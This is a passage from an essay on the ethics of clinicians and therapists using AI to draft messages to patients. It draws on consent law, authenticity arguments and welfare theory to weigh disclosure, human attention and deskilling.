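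Some clients agree with Hatherley about decision support. In *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* (2026), one man compared his doctor to a plumber, whose tools he doesn't ask about: "It's his tool, he doesn't need to tell me." Another participant preferred to know, so that he could tell when AI had influenced his doctor's opinion. Both views sound reasonable, which makes it hard to apply a legal test that refers to a single reasonable client.

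AI can affect a client's autonomy by bringing in values the client doesn't share. IBM's Watson for Oncology favoured treatments that prolong life over those that protect its quality. A diabetes program called DreaMed Advisor Pro recommends insulin doses that keep blood sugar under control, but these doses can raise the risk of dangerously low blood sugar. Some systems are also so opaque that a doctor may be unable to explain why they suggested one diagnosis rather than another.

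Hatherley answers that textbooks contain values too, and that a doctor who uses AI can still discuss the options with her client. Disclosing the AI wouldn't make its recommendation easier to understand, since a doctor who doesn't understand it could still say only that it came from the AI. This seems right but incomplete. A client choosing between a longer life and a more comfortable one needs to be told about that choice, and she can make it without knowing about the software. But she depends on her doctor to notice which option the software favours.

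In 1989 the physician Howard Brody suggested a more demanding standard, under which consent is adequate when the doctor has made her basic thinking transparent to the client, in effect by reasoning aloud. A doctor who relied on AI would then have to say so. Cohen observes that doctors already break this rule constantly by not mentioning the colleagues and articles they rely on. He doesn't think this refutes Brody, but it makes the proposal more radical than it looks.

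### Consent as an excuse

Hatherley also thinks a duty to disclose could do harm. A hospital that had told its clients about a badly tested system might cite the disclosure to deny responsibility when something went wrong.

Consent can make permissible what would otherwise be wrong or illegal, such as cutting a person open. But Spector-Bagdady and London argue that consent can't justify using an AI tool that nobody has shown to be safe, effective and fair. Clients can't judge those things, and health services owe them working tools whether or not they sign a form. The form is also often what Spector-Bagdady and London call "front-door consent", which clients must sign to be treated at the clinic at all.

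They disagree with Cohen, who thinks the case for disclosure is especially strong when a physician lacks good grounds for believing an AI recommendation. They accept that a reasonable client would want to know this, but argue that if the physician has credible reason to think the tool is faulty, asking the client's permission doesn't make it acceptable to use. A health service should have evidence that its AI tools work before deciding which uses to offer clients as a choice, such as a chatbot that screens for depression before a therapy appointment, and which to treat as part of the clinic's equipment, such as an automatic alert for sepsis.

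None of this makes disclosure unnecessary. A surgeon who warns a patient about bleeding is still liable if he cuts carelessly. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* (2026) describes consent as a process and not a liability waiver, and a clinic could likewise tell clients about AI drafts and remain fully answerable for every message. The argument does rule out sending clients a draft that no practitioner has read and merely adding a notice that it may contain errors, because that would leave the checking to the client.

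It is less obvious whether clients should have a choice about AI-drafted messages. Spector-Bagdady and London give individual choice more weight where a decision concerns the client's own life and has little effect on others. A sepsis alert runs for the whole ward, and a hospital can't easily switch it off for one person. But a nurse can write one client's messages herself with little extra time, so drafting seems closer to the depression chatbot than to the sepsis alert. Some uses of AI don't need to be disclosed at all, such as choosing a hospital's hand sanitiser supplier, a hypothetical example from *Challenges in Pursuing AI Transparency* (Ellertson and Sharp, 2025).

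### When the conversation is the treatment

Hatherley distinguishes decision support from systems that help deliver treatment, such as surgical robots, and doesn't discuss whether practitioners must disclose their use of treatment systems. Conversation is a large part of the treatment in psychotherapy, so software that supplies a therapist's replies is more like a surgical robot than a journal article the therapist once read. His argument therefore doesn't cover therapy at levels 3 to 5, under his own distinction.

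His charge of irrationality is also harder to make there. A client who wants the most accurate reading of her scan defeats her own purpose if she rejects a more accurate reader because it is a machine. But a client who enters therapy usually wants a person to listen and respond to her, as well as advice that works, so she can believe that AI would find better words and still want her therapist's. People make a similar choice when they ask an old friend to speak at their wedding, knowing that someone else would give a funnier speech.

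*Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models in Surgical Shared Decision-Making* (Koliou, Kourtidis and colleagues, 2026) describes a randomised British experiment in which most participants (87.6%) judged consent valid when AI supported the process. Satisfaction was 59.5%, compared with over 93% when the researchers attributed the same exchange to a junior doctor or a surgeon. Participants' dissatisfaction doesn't prove that they would have refused, which a strict test of materiality requires.

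A client's wish for a human also has to be reasonable. Cohen mentions research participants who thought they were playing a game against a person when their opponent was a computer, and who would have declined had they known because their religion forbade video games. He also imagines a man who rejects AI because his brother died in an assembly-line accident involving it. Cohen says the information has to be something that would matter to a reasonable person in their position, not just to them.

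The wish for a human therapist easily meets this test. Many therapists call the therapeutic relationship irreplaceable, and they can't consistently claim that no reasonable client would care whether her therapist was responding to her.

Courts have faced a similar question in cases of "ghost surgery", where someone other than the agreed surgeon operates. In *Perna v. Pirozzi* (New Jersey, 1983), a man with kidney stones asked his urologist, Dr Pirozzi, to operate. Two of Pirozzi's colleagues did so while he was off duty, unaware that the consent form named Pirozzi. The court held that a patient has a right to know who will operate, and it treated the claim against the two surgeons as one of battery, meaning unauthorised physical contact. A Pennsylvania court later noted that a victim of battery can win nominal damages even if the contact did no harm, so the substitute's skill would not defeat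 the claim.

Cohen thinks that the best comparison for anyone arguing that silence about AI breaches informed consent is an operation performed by someone other than the expected surgeon, though he isn't sure how persuasive it is. People expect a particular person to perform their surgery more than they expect a doctor to form a recommendation alone. But therapy clients also expect a particular person, often the same one every week for a year. An Oklahoma case weakens the comparison. The court required consent before a non-doctor performed significant parts of an operation because it reasoned that this raised the risk of injury, whereas a well-written AI reply may not raise any risk.

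British clients have a more modest entitlement. Pruski notes that the National Health Service doesn't promise anyone a particular doctor, but clients may assume that a qualified practitioner will treat them. If a surgeon let a trained vet operate, the vet could face a charge of battery even if the operation went perfectly. A client at level 5 is in a similar position to the vet's patient, although nobody touches her, because she agreed to a counsellor and received something that isn't a counsellor of any kind, however good its replies are.

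At level 3, where a therapist reads and edits the draft, the substitution is only partial and the comparison is weaker. *Perna* also suggests an easy remedy. The court said that doctors in a group practice may tell patients beforehand that any of them might operate, and patients can agree to that. A clinic could likewise ask clients to agree to AI drafts in general when they register.

The argument from consent applies less well to the nurse's condolence. A widow doesn't accept or refuse a condolence as she would a course of therapy, and people don't ask her permission before offering one. If an undisclosed AI draft wrongs her, deception explains the wrong better than a lack of consent does. Consent matters only indirectly, because the message may influence her later decisions about whether to stay with the clinic and what to confide in the nurse.

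These cases also show that a therapist's duty to disclose AI should depend on how much of what the client came for is supplied by AI. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law* (2025), Sara Gerke recommends a popular compromise, "proportionate transparency", under which a physician has a greater duty to explain AI the more it influences treatment decisions. That is sensible for diagnosis. But AI could write every word of a therapist's supportive messages without influencing any treatment decisions, and under this rule the therapist would have almost nothing to disclose.

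### Tired therapists and standard phrases

If human attention is part of what a therapy client agrees to, anything that reduces it might also be material. A therapist may have slept only four hours. A helpline counsellor may be handling several chats at once, or using a sentence from her training manual that she has already sent to fifty people. Nobody thinks they must disclose these things before the conversation starts, so requiring them to disclose AI may seem arbitrary.

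Most courts would sympathise, since the large majority, Cohen reports, have refused to make doctors disclose even their inexperience because they consider only information about the procedure material. Wisconsin is an exception. In *Johnson v. Kokemoor*, a surgeon said before a woman's brain surgery that he had performed comparable operations "dozens" of times, though hers was of a harder kind. She became quadriplegic after the surgery, and the court held that a reasonable person would have considered his experience material.

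Clients already know that therapists get tired and learn techniques, so a warning about either would tell them little. But most clients don't yet know that a therapist's replies might come from software. This difference may not last, because clients could come to expect AI just as they expect fatigue.

A more durable difference may be that AI can make an inattentive therapist sound attentive. A tired therapist usually seems tired, as with the yawn, and the client can draw her own conclusions. Declan's therapist had run out of ideas for helping him, and Declan might have noticed sooner if ChatGPT hadn't kept supplying them. A client has more need to be told about the AI when she can't see how much attention she is getting.

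Scripts are a harder case. A counsellor who reads standard sentences for a whole hour may be giving her client less thought than one who chooses carefully among AI suggestions. Anyone who thinks regular AI use is material to consent should probably accept that scripting whole sessions is material too. A client who paid for psychotherapy and was read a script would have a fair complaint. A single phrase is too trivial to mention, whether it is a stock phrase or comes from AI. The objection therefore shows that the duty to disclose has a threshold. Therapists needn't report every borrowed sentence, but they should tell clients if AI regularly supplies their responses.

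A regular practice is also easier to disclose than a passing state. A clinic can describe its use of AI in a sentence or two, whereas a therapist's tiredness changes by the hour and may have private causes.

More disclosure isn't always better. Cohen warns that long lists of information make it harder for clients to tell important risks from trivial ones. In *Patients' experiences and attitudes toward the use of real‐time artificial intelligence‐assisted colonoscopy* (2026), one participant thought that mentioning AI would only make people wonder about the tube: "Is it twice as big? And does it hurt four times as much?" Clinics could ask clients whether they want to know, but Cohen doubts that people can answer without some idea of what they would learn. He compares it to asking someone whether she would like to hear what people said about her yesterday. A clinic can reduce this difficulty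 by telling clients that AI drafts some messages, then asking whether they want to know which ones.

### Treatment, private data and research

A client can agree to care without agreeing to everything a practitioner might do with her words. Koliou and colleagues point out that "consent for medical AI" can mean consent to the treatment itself, to the role of AI in it, or to the handling of personal data. Permission to include a client in research is separate from all three.

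Consent to share a client's data is separate from consent to use AI in their treatment. When Declan's therapist typed Declan's words into ChatGPT, the therapist needed permission to send them to an outside company, whatever he did with the answers. If a clinic ran a language model on its own computers without telling its clients, no data would leave the building, but the clients still wouldn't know who had chosen the words they read. And a client who is happy for AI to draft her messages hasn't agreed to let a technology company keep them.

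Gerke and Simon discuss an invented client, XY, who at first refuses to let an AI tool record an appointment because XY wants to ask about cannabis and psychedelic mushrooms without being recorded. A medical assistant says that most patients consent. The doctor says that she relies on the tool for her notes and asks whether XY has a specific concern. XY gives in, but says no when the doctor later asks whether there are any other questions, so the doctor never learns what XY had come to discuss.

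Consent to one use of data doesn't cover others. Gerke and Simon describe an American chiropractor whose clients had signed forms allowing him to record them for medical purposes. He used the recordings to teach other chiropractors how to persuade people to buy long courses of treatment, and a court convicted him under the federal wiretapping law. Similarly, a therapist's client who has agreed to AI note-taking hasn't agreed to let a company train its next model on her sessions.

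Research needs its own consent because the aim of learning something may conflict with doing what is best for the client. In *Moore v. Regents of California*, a physician removed a man's spleen without disclosing his plan to develop a line of cells from it. The California Supreme Court held that physicians must disclose research or financial interests that may affect their judgment. If a helpline tests how its users rate AI drafts, as Koko did, it has an interest in those conversations beyond helping the users, even if the drafts are excellent.

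Such a test might not work if everyone knew which messages came from AI. Cohen mentions second-order consent, an approach from research ethics in which participants agree to join a study that may deceive them, without knowing whether or how it will. Similarly, a helpline could ask its users whether they would accept, for a month, messages that either a person or an AI might have written, and leave out anyone who refused.

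## Can words of care be authentic if AI wrote them?

Suppose the widow had agreed to AI drafts when she registered with the clinic. Her nurse could then send an AI-drafted condolence without deceiving her or exceeding her consent. The widow could still feel that it hadn't really come from the nurse. Her complaint would be about authenticity, the match between what a practitioner expresses and what the practitioner thinks, feels and has done.

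People who call a message authentic may mean any of four things. If a nurse sends a widow a condolence note, for example, they may mean that the nurse feels the sorrow she expresses, that she chose the words, that she put some effort and attention into the note, or that it responds to this widow and this death and wouldn't suit anybody else.

Even without AI, a letter can be sincere and in the writer's own words but not written for the person who receives it. In *ChatGPT and Emotional Outsourcing*, the philosopher Weirich (2023) imagines a man who writes a love letter to one partner and, after they break up, sends it to the next. He chose every word and worked hard on it, and he may feel the same way now, but he didn't write it for her. Weirich uses "emotional outsourcing" for handing an emotional task to someone or something else, and here the lover has left the task to his earlier self.

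How authentic the nurse's condolence is depends on how she uses the tool:

| What the nurse does | Felt | Chosen | Effort | Particular |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reads the news, changes one line of the draft and sends it | Probably | One line, and the decision to send | Little | Partly |
| Grieves but can't find words, tells the AI what she wants to say and reworks the result | Yes | Partly | Yes | Yes |
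| Sends the draft unread | No | No | None | Only in the wording |
| Types "sorry for your loss" without AI while thinking about lunch | No | Barely | Little | No |

A nurse's decision to send an AI draft gives its words some authenticity. Similarly, a woman who reads twenty cards in a shop before she finds the right one has chosen its verse, although she didn't write it. But the drafting tool gives the nurse only one message, already addressed to the patient, so the nurse makes less of a choice than the woman in the shop.

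The choice of words can't be the most important of the four. The grieving nurse may have known the husband from years of appointments, and she has everything a condolence needs except the sentences. If authenticity depended only on who composed them, her message would be less authentic than the one from the nurse who was thinking about lunch, which is absurd.

A draft that nobody at the clinic has read may still seem personal. The model has the client's record, so it can mention the husband's name or his long illness even if nobody at the clinic has thought about him. Before AI, a detail like that was good evidence that someone had thought about him.

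### Rogers and the genuine therapist

Psychotherapists were arguing about genuineness long before chatbots. Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who founded client-centred therapy, listed six conditions for therapy to work in *The Necessary and Sufficient Conditions of Therapeutic Personality Change* (1957). One is that the therapist be "congruent", or genuine, which means that in the relationship with the client he must be aware of what he actually feels and not hide behind a façade. Rogers included unwelcome feelings, such as being afraid of the client or too preoccupied with his own problems to listen. The therapist needn't disclose all of these, but he shouldn't mislead the client about himself, and if a feeling gets in the way, he may need to discuss it with the client or a colleague.

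Rogers thought clients needed their therapist to be genuine in order to change, though many later therapists have doubted this. His account of genuineness can still be right even if he was wrong about whether clients need it. It concerns the therapist's state more than where the words came from, so the grieving nurse could be genuine in his sense even with borrowed words.

Declan's therapist could not be genuine in Rogers's sense, because he used ChatGPT to hide that he was stuck. Rogers would have wanted him to notice that he was stuck and perhaps to say so. By that standard, the therapist's tearful admission at the next session was more genuine than anything in the fluent session before it.

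### Human care is acted too

A defender of AI drafts can object that practitioners often put on their warmth. In *The Managed Heart*, a study of how employers manage the feelings of flight attendants and bill collectors, Hochschild (1983) distinguished two ways of acting. In surface acting, a person changes only what she shows, as with a painted-on smile. She deceives others about her feelings but not herself. In deep acting, she works on the feeling itself, and the display follows from it. One young man told Hochschild that he was less upset about a close friend's mental breakdown than he thought he should be, so he pictured his friend in the hospital to make himself feel it properly.

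Eric Larson and Xin Yao urged doctors to practise both deep and surface acting consciously, separately or together, according to the University of Washington's *Acting techniques may help doctors empathize with their patients* (2005). In their commentary, *Clinical empathy as emotional labor in the patient-physician relationship*, they argue that doctors who engage in empathy heal more effectively and get more satisfaction from their work. Medical schools increasingly teach the outward signs of empathy, as Vinson and Underman (2025) describe in *Clinical Empathy as Emotional Labor in Medical Work*. Students learn to sit beside the client, make eye contact and touch her shoulder in a comforting way. If doctors can be taught these gestures, it seems unfair to object to words of care because an AI wrote them.

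Words of care can be inauthentic even when a human wrote them. Surface acting, or showing a feeling one doesn't have, is about as inauthentic as sending an AI draft one doesn't feel. Deep acting is different because it involves trying to feel the emotion. A doctor who pictures her client going home to an empty house has given that client her attention and may come to feel the concern she is trying to express. An AI draft supplies the words this effort might have led to, so she can send them without making the effort. She could still picture the empty house before sending the message, but the tool gives her no reason to.

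Clients can also take ordinary acting into account. Hochschild observed that customers discount any friendliness they attribute to company policy ("It's her job to be friendly") and keep what seems meant for them. A client can discount a doctor's trained manner in the same way, but she can't do this with software she doesn't know about.

### Battisti's argument from an apology

In *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI*, the philosopher Davide Battisti (2025) gives a fuller account of what is wrong with presenting AI-written words as one's own. The paper imagines a couple, Jamie and Kia, who are arguing by text message. Jamie pastes Kia's messages into ChatGPT, reviews its replies and sends them to her. The replies match what Jamie intends, are better than Jamie could have written, and persuade Kia, so the argument ends. Even so, many people feel that Jamie has done something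 wrong.

Battisti considers three explanations and finds each incomplete. The first is that Jamie kept the AI secret, but Kia might be just as unhappy if Jamie had told her. Similarly, a student hides a cheat sheet because using it is wrong, and it would still be wrong if he didn't hide it. The second is that Jamie was lazy, but some people apologise well with hardly any effort and nobody blames them. The third is that Jamie doesn't care enough about the relationship, but someone who usually avoids arguments and doesn't trust their own way with words might turn to ChatGPT because they care a great deal.

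He thinks the missing explanation is authenticity, though not of the kind philosophers usually discuss, which is being true to oneself. It is doubtful that anyone can identify a "true self", and Kia certainly can't inspect Jamie's, so she could hardly complain that Jamie had failed to live up to it. Battisti proposes a second-person authenticity, which the other person in the relationship assesses. It has two conditions:

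- (a) The agent is the author of the action, in the sense that she goes through the thinking and feeling needed to bring it about.
- (b) The action fits her practical identity, meaning the patterns of thinking, behaving and reacting that she has shown the other person over time.

Authorship isn't enough without the second condition. If a man who seldom drinks gets drunk and makes crude jokes to his partner, he is the author of the jokes, but she can fairly say that they weren't like him. The condition still allows people to change. If a shy man takes acting classes and grows bolder, his partner can follow the change and understand why he wanted it.

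Battisti then separates two kinds of obligation between partners. An outcome-based obligation requires only that the job gets done. If one partner has agreed to mow the lawn but is bad at it, he can pay a gardener, and the other will probably be pleased. An authenticity-based obligation requires the partner to do it himself. If his partner's sister dies and he is bad at comforting people, he can't send a psychologist in his place, even a good one, because his partner wants comfort from him.

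An apology also creates an authenticity-based obligation, which Jamie fails to fulfil. Jamie couldn't have produced those messages, so they don't fit the person Kia knows, and condition (b) fails. Even if Jamie had uploaded all the couple's past conversations so that ChatGPT could imitate Jamie perfectly, condition (a) would still fail, because Jamie wouldn't have worked out what to say. The apology needn't be original, since everyone reuses phrases, but its ideas have to come from Jamie's own thoughts and feelings about Kia.

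People also ask friends for help with quarrels. Battisti sees no problem with a friend who asks questions until Jamie understands the quarrel better, or with using ChatGPT in the same way. He accepts that a friend who dictates the reply raises the same difficulty as ChatGPT writing it. The difference is that friends are sometimes busy, bad at it or unwilling, while AI is always available and rarely refuses.

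The term "second-person" could mislead. It means that Jamie owes the apology to Kia and that she has to judge it from what she can see, but her judgment can be wrong. Since she doesn't know about ChatGPT, she might well judge the messages to be authentic, and she would be mistaken, because condition (a) depends on what Jamie did. Secrecy adds to the wrong by hiding evidence she needs, but on Battisti's account openness wouldn't remove the wrong. A husband who openly sends a psychologist to console his wife has still not consoled her himself. If the account applies to care, a notice disclosing the use of AI under the nurse's condolence would make the message honest, but it still wouldn't be the nurse's own.

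### Lavazza's reply

Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, shares some of these concerns but argues that AI can support authenticity between partners if they use it reflectively. In his version of the story, Jamie refines the instructions, adjusts the language and alters the replies until they seem right, rather than just pasting and sending them. Battisti (2025), in *Co-authoring Apologies with ChatGPT Can Support Relationships but not Second-Person Authenticity*, sets out Lavazza's two main arguments and answers both.

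First, Jamie may recognise their own limits and use ChatGPT to find words they would never have found alone. Battisti agrees that this can show commitment, provided Jamie is open about it. But Kia can't tell which parts came from Jamie, or whether the relationship would survive without outside help. He thinks she can at best postpone her judgement and see whether Jamie learns to apologise better. Lavazza says something similar, so their papers disagree less than the titles suggest. To keep its use clearly acceptable, Battisti would limit ChatGPT to proofreading, such as correcting typos or pointing out a sentence that Kia could misunderstand.

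Lavazza's second argument comes from Kant, for whom an action has moral worth when a person does it out of duty, whether or not it comes naturally. On this view, Jamie deserves credit for using ChatGPT out of a sense of duty to apologise. Battisti replies that authenticity never required doing what comes naturally. An arrogant man who hates apologising should still apologise, and do it himself. Battisti adds that people can only have a duty to do what they are able to do, so Jamie owes Kia the plainer apology Jamie can manage alone, not the better one that needs ChatGPT.

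That last point doesn't weaken Lavazza's argument much, because he only needs the better apology to be admirable, and many admirable things go beyond duty. The argument from Kia's uncertainty also has a gap, since her difficulty in telling who wrote what doesn't prove that Jamie thought too little. Jamie could clear up much of that uncertainty by showing her the first attempt and the instructions to ChatGPT. If those contained the substance of the apology, it is hard to see what Kia would still be missing. The grieving nurse who reworks her draft fits Lavazza's version of the story, while the nurse who changes one line is much closer to Battisti's.

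### Lovers and practitioners

Battisti leaves open whether doctors have authenticity-based obligations to their clients. He imagines a headset that reads a client's emotions during an appointment and suggests what the doctor should say. If doctors owe their clients only good outcomes, the headset would be excellent. He suggests that giving a diagnosis, where the client mainly needs clear information, may differ from comforting her or talking about what the disease means for her life.

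Much of what supports his argument is missing from a clinic. Kia chose Jamie for who Jamie is, but most clients don't choose their nurse, and a colleague may take over at the end of the shift. A client who has had four short messages from a nurse also has little idea what would be in character for her, so there is little basis for applying condition (b). And practitioners owe their clients competence and concern, not love; a widow might be alarmed if her nurse seemed as grief-stricken as the family.

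On the other hand, Battisti says that what partners owe each other depends on their reasonable mutual expectations, and people expect personal effort from others besides their partners. PsyPost's *Psychology shows why using AI for Valentine's Day could be disastrous* reports research in which people reacted worst to a company's AI-written messages when they expected personal effort, for instance when a boss expressed sympathy after a tragedy. The article also describes experiments in which people felt as guilty about sending a message as their own when a friend had secretly written it as when AI had. They felt less guilty when the recipient was only an acquaintance. People apparently expect personal words less in more distant relationships, but they still expect them at work.

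A condolence from a clinic seems to fall between mowing the lawn, which someone else can do for you, and consoling a spouse, which a man can't send his brother to do. Another nurse who knew the husband could write it and sign her own name, and the widow would have no complaint. So the task doesn't belong to one particular person, but whoever does it has to have taken in the news. A nurse who reads about the death and thinks about the man for a minute before sending an AI draft has done part of this, while one who sends the draft unread has done none of it.

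Therapists are closer to Jamie's position. A client may have chosen her therapist carefully, seen her weekly for a year and learned how she reacts. Hope's therapist had never had a dog, so her polished words about losing one didn't fit her own experience. She could have written that she had never had a dog and wasn't sure what to say, but knew how much this one had meant to Hope. That message would have been less well written, but it would have met both of Battisti's conditions.

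### The argument from effort

In *The Machine Speaks*, Hartford and Stein (2024) value the effort behind a message for a reason that doesn't depend on intimacy. They argue that effort reveals care and can also generate it. A husband who nurses his wife through a long illness shows his love for her, and he may come to love her more by doing it. Likewise, someone struggling for the right words may think she is getting nowhere, but she is trying to understand what the other person is going through. Hartford and Stein regard that struggle as the real experience of compassion, and think the words are hollow without it.

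They also use birthday greetings to show what happens when the effort disappears. Remembering a friend's birthday used to mean something, but then Facebook began sending reminders. Now people can schedule a greeting without thinking of the friend at all, so it means about as much as a birthday message from a bank.

Effort can reveal care only if the recipient can see it, and she can be fooled, as Clarke was by her therapist's long email. The claim that effort generates care doesn't depend on what the recipient sees. If the nurse spends five minutes thinking about what the widow has lost, she is more likely to ask after her in the spring, whether or not the widow ever learns how the message was written. Hartford and Stein's argument is philosophical and untested, but it is plausible, and it gives a clinic a reason to worry about AI drafts that no client has noticed.

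Effort is only a rough measure of care, though. A trainee who rewrites a condolence six times because she is afraid of her supervisor has worked hard but thought mainly about the supervisor. And a nurse who saves five minutes by sending an AI draft can use them to phone the widow, which most people would count as more care. The argument from effort still counts against AI drafts when the saved time goes to something else, as it usually will in a busy clinic.

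Experiments show that people read effort as a sign of care. In *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*, Claessens, Veitch and Everett (2025) ran six studies in which 3,935 British participants judged people who used AI for tasks ranging from computer code and daily schedules to love letters, apologies and wedding vows. Participants criticised people far less for using AI on practical tasks. They saw those who used it for personal messages as less caring, less authentic, less trustworthy and lazier. These negative judgements persisted when the writing was good (Collins, *Using AI for love letters can backfire, new study finds*), and when people finished the task themselves, gave good reasons for using AI and were honest about it (University of Kent, *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence*).

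The participants' distinction between practical and personal tasks looks very like Battisti's between the lawn and the bereavement, though they presumably didn't know his work. Part of their explanation was that less effort suggests a person cares less about the task. But they were judging strangers, with little else to go on. A widow who has known her nurse for six years has much better evidence of whether the nurse cares.

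The penalty may also be milder than it sounds. *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) tested two explanations for why people see less warmth in someone whose thanks or apology carries an AI label. They might take the AI as a sign that the sender is cold and calculating, or merely treat the message as weaker evidence that she is warm. The experiments supported the second. Readers seem to discount the message, much as Hochschild's airline passengers discounted the smile, without concluding that the sender has no feelings.

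### Second languages, disability and exhaustion

A rule that practitioners must always find their own words would be cruel to some of them. A nurse from Manila might write a condolence in Tagalog and have AI translate it for an English-speaking widow. The nurse felt the sympathy, worked on the message and wrote it for this woman, and only the English words aren't hers. Battisti himself treats translation as a clear case where AI doesn't harm authenticity, and he thinks it could even strengthen the relationship between couples who don't share a first language. The same reasoning applies to a dyslexic doctor who uses software to correct his spelling.

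Some disabilities affect the choice of words more directly. An autistic counsellor may feel very sorry for a client but not know which customary phrases to use. Weirich argues that the taboo on visible scripts is ableist, since everyone relies on scripts to some extent and many neurodivergent people find explicit ones easier to live with. If the counsellor tells the AI what has happened and what he wants the client to know, then checks that the result says it, his message is felt, particular and the product of some effort, much more so than the lunchtime nurse's. The case supports the earlier conclusion that the choice of words isn't the most important of the four qualities. But an autistic counsellor has no more justification than anyone else for sending drafts unread.

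Exhaustion is a harder case, because a tired practitioner may have no attention to give. A nurse who has lost four clients in a week may have no sorrow left. Weirich wonders whether it could be a mercy to let a model that feels nothing write the first draft of a sympathy letter. Hardy (2022), in *Empathy and Calm as Social Resources in Clinical Practice*, points out that the emotional labour of showing empathy can make clinicians lose their calm, which they need just as much as empathy.

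These are good reasons to ask less of the nurse, but they don't make an AI draft sent in her name any more authentic. There are other ways to lighten her work. She could write "I'm so sorry. I'll call you on Monday" in ten seconds, and the message would be entirely hers if she does call. Hardy suggests that clinicians can express empathy socially as well as individually, so a colleague with more emotional energy could write, or the whole team could sign a card.

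Hochschild's preface to the 2012 edition of her book gives managers a reason to be wary of AI drafts. She describes a Boston hospital that laid off staff and moved its nurses from unit to unit. Listening to a client's story or patting her arm stopped counting as work because it didn't appear on the charts. The nurses still did these things where they could, and made arrangements that left them too little time look better than they were. AI drafts could maintain that appearance at very little cost.

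### Losing the skill

Practitioners who rely on AI drafts may also get worse at comforting people. In The Hastings Center's *Artificial Empathy*, Daliya Rizvi, a student and hospital volunteer who hopes to become a clinician, describes opening ChatGPT when she struggled with a difficult message to a patient. It produced an articulate, compassionate reply within seconds, and she was unsettled by how natural the substitution felt. She fears that future doctors will be able to discuss suffering competently without knowing how to stay present with it.

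Hartford and Stein doubt that practitioners will learn from the drafts, even though many of the drafts express sympathy better than hurried doctors do. They say that relying on a spell-checker doesn't improve anyone's spelling, and that storing phone numbers in a phone doesn't help anyone remember more of them. Most people can manage without those skills because the device is always there. But a nurse who walks into a room where a man has just died has no draft to read from, unless she is wearing something like Battisti's headset.

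The comparison with spelling may be too pessimistic. People have learned to write difficult letters from other people's examples for centuries, and Anthony became bolder by speaking lines that someone else had written. Hochschild quotes Nietzsche's remark that a man who always wears a friendly mask ends up friendly. But Anthony and the man in the mask both had to act the part themselves. A practitioner probably learns more from a draft if she has first tried a few sentences of her own and can see where they fell short. Most portal tools instead give her a draft before she has typed anything.

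## If the client feels helped and never finds out, is anything lost?

Suppose Ana and Beth both lost their husbands in the spring, and each texts a counselling service twice a week. The replies are signed "Joan", the name of a real counsellor at the service. Joan reads everything Ana sends and answers it herself. Software writes Beth's replies, and nobody at the service reads either side of her conversation (level 5 on the scale of mediation). The two women happen to write the same messages and get the same answers, word for word. By autumn both are sleeping again and back at work, and both would say that Joan got them through it. Beth never learns that her replies came from software.

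The service has deceived Beth and gone beyond what she agreed to. But you can wrong someone without making her worse off. A landlord does this if he lets himself into a tenant's flat, looks around and leaves everything as he found it. If Beth is like the tenant, the service could say that it did her a small wrong and a great deal of good. Whether that is fair depends on whether Beth's life has gone any worse than Ana's.

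One medical answer is that nothing is lost. In *Agentic AI, Medical Morality, and the Transformation of the Patient-Physician Relationship*, Ranisch and Salloch (2026) consider the view that the norms of the patient-physician relationship, such as trust and confidentiality, matter because they help restore health. If so, they reason, changing the norms may be justifiable when an arrangement that includes AI works equally well. Beth recovered as fully as Ana, so by this standard Joan's attention was only one way to get a result that software also achieved. But Ranisch and Salloch would allow such changes only if medicine still served its core goals of health and well-being, and philosophers disagree about what well-being is.

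### Three theories of welfare

In *Robots in aged care*, Sparrow (2015) describes an imaginary nursing home where robots do all the work, the residents are happy, and no outsider has entered the building for five years. Sparrow uses the main theories of welfare to explain what would be wrong with it.

Hedonists think that a life goes well to the extent that it contains pleasure and is free of pain. Ana and Beth had the same experiences, so on this theory neither is better off. Sparrow rejects hedonism because strapping people to their beds and keeping them in ecstasy on a morphine drip would be a terrible way to care for them. The example shows that happiness isn't everything. But the drugged patients have lost their friends, their plans and their ability to think, and Beth has kept all of these, so a critic of hedonism still has to say what she is missing.

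On desire-satisfaction theories, a person's life goes well if she gets what she wants, and believing she has it isn't enough. If Beth wanted someone to listen to her, she didn't get that. But if she only wanted to sleep through the night again, she got what she wanted. Most grieving people presumably want both to varying degrees, and it seems right that the loss should be greater for those who care more about having someone listen.

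One problem with desire theories is that some desires seem worthless. Sparrow's examples are a person who wants nothing from life except a large collection of bottle-tops and a depressed person who wants all her old projects to collapse. The wish for a human listener is not worthless in this way. A more relevant problem is that people lower their hopes to suit their circumstances. A lonely client may have stopped wanting anyone's attention because she has learned not to expect it, and a desire theory would then imply that she loses nothing when software answers her.

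Objective-list theories avoid this result. They hold that some things, such as health, friendship and freedom from pain, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. Sparrow puts two kinds of social relationship on the list, recognition and respect. Someone has recognition when others acknowledge her as a particular person and a valued member of the community, and respect when they give her aims the same weight as anyone else's. An insult denies recognition, and an assault denies respect. Since Sparrow thinks machines can provide neither, he concludes that the residents of his nursing home lose out even if they never notice.

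By the same reasoning, Beth lost six months of Joan's recognition. But the residents Sparrow describes see nobody, while Beth may have a sister who rings every evening, so her loss may be smaller than theirs. Clients lose more when they have fewer other people in their lives.

Objective lists can look too convenient here, since anyone who thinks Beth missed something can add it to the list. Sparrow answers that people's lists of what makes a life go well overlap a great deal. That is probably true of friendship and health. It is less clear that many people would list a counsellor's attention as a good separate from the comfort it brings.

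### The experience machine

The best-known argument that more than experience matters comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagined a machine that could give people any experiences they wanted and make them believe those experiences were real. Most readers don't much want to plug in. They would be keen to if experience were all that mattered to them, so apparently they also want to actually do things and have real friends. Beth's counselling was like a small version of this machine, because it gave her the experience of being heard when nobody was hearing her.

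De Brigard (2010), in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?*, instead explains the refusal by status quo bias, the tendency to prefer things as they already are. One way to test for this bias is to reverse the scenario. Suppose a credible source tells you that you are in an experience machine now, and can either leave for a reality you know nothing about or forget the conversation and stay. Philosophy Break's *Does Nozick’s Experience Machine Refute Hedonism?* reports that most people in empirical studies would stay. If they valued reality as much as Nozick's readers seem to, more of them should want to leave.

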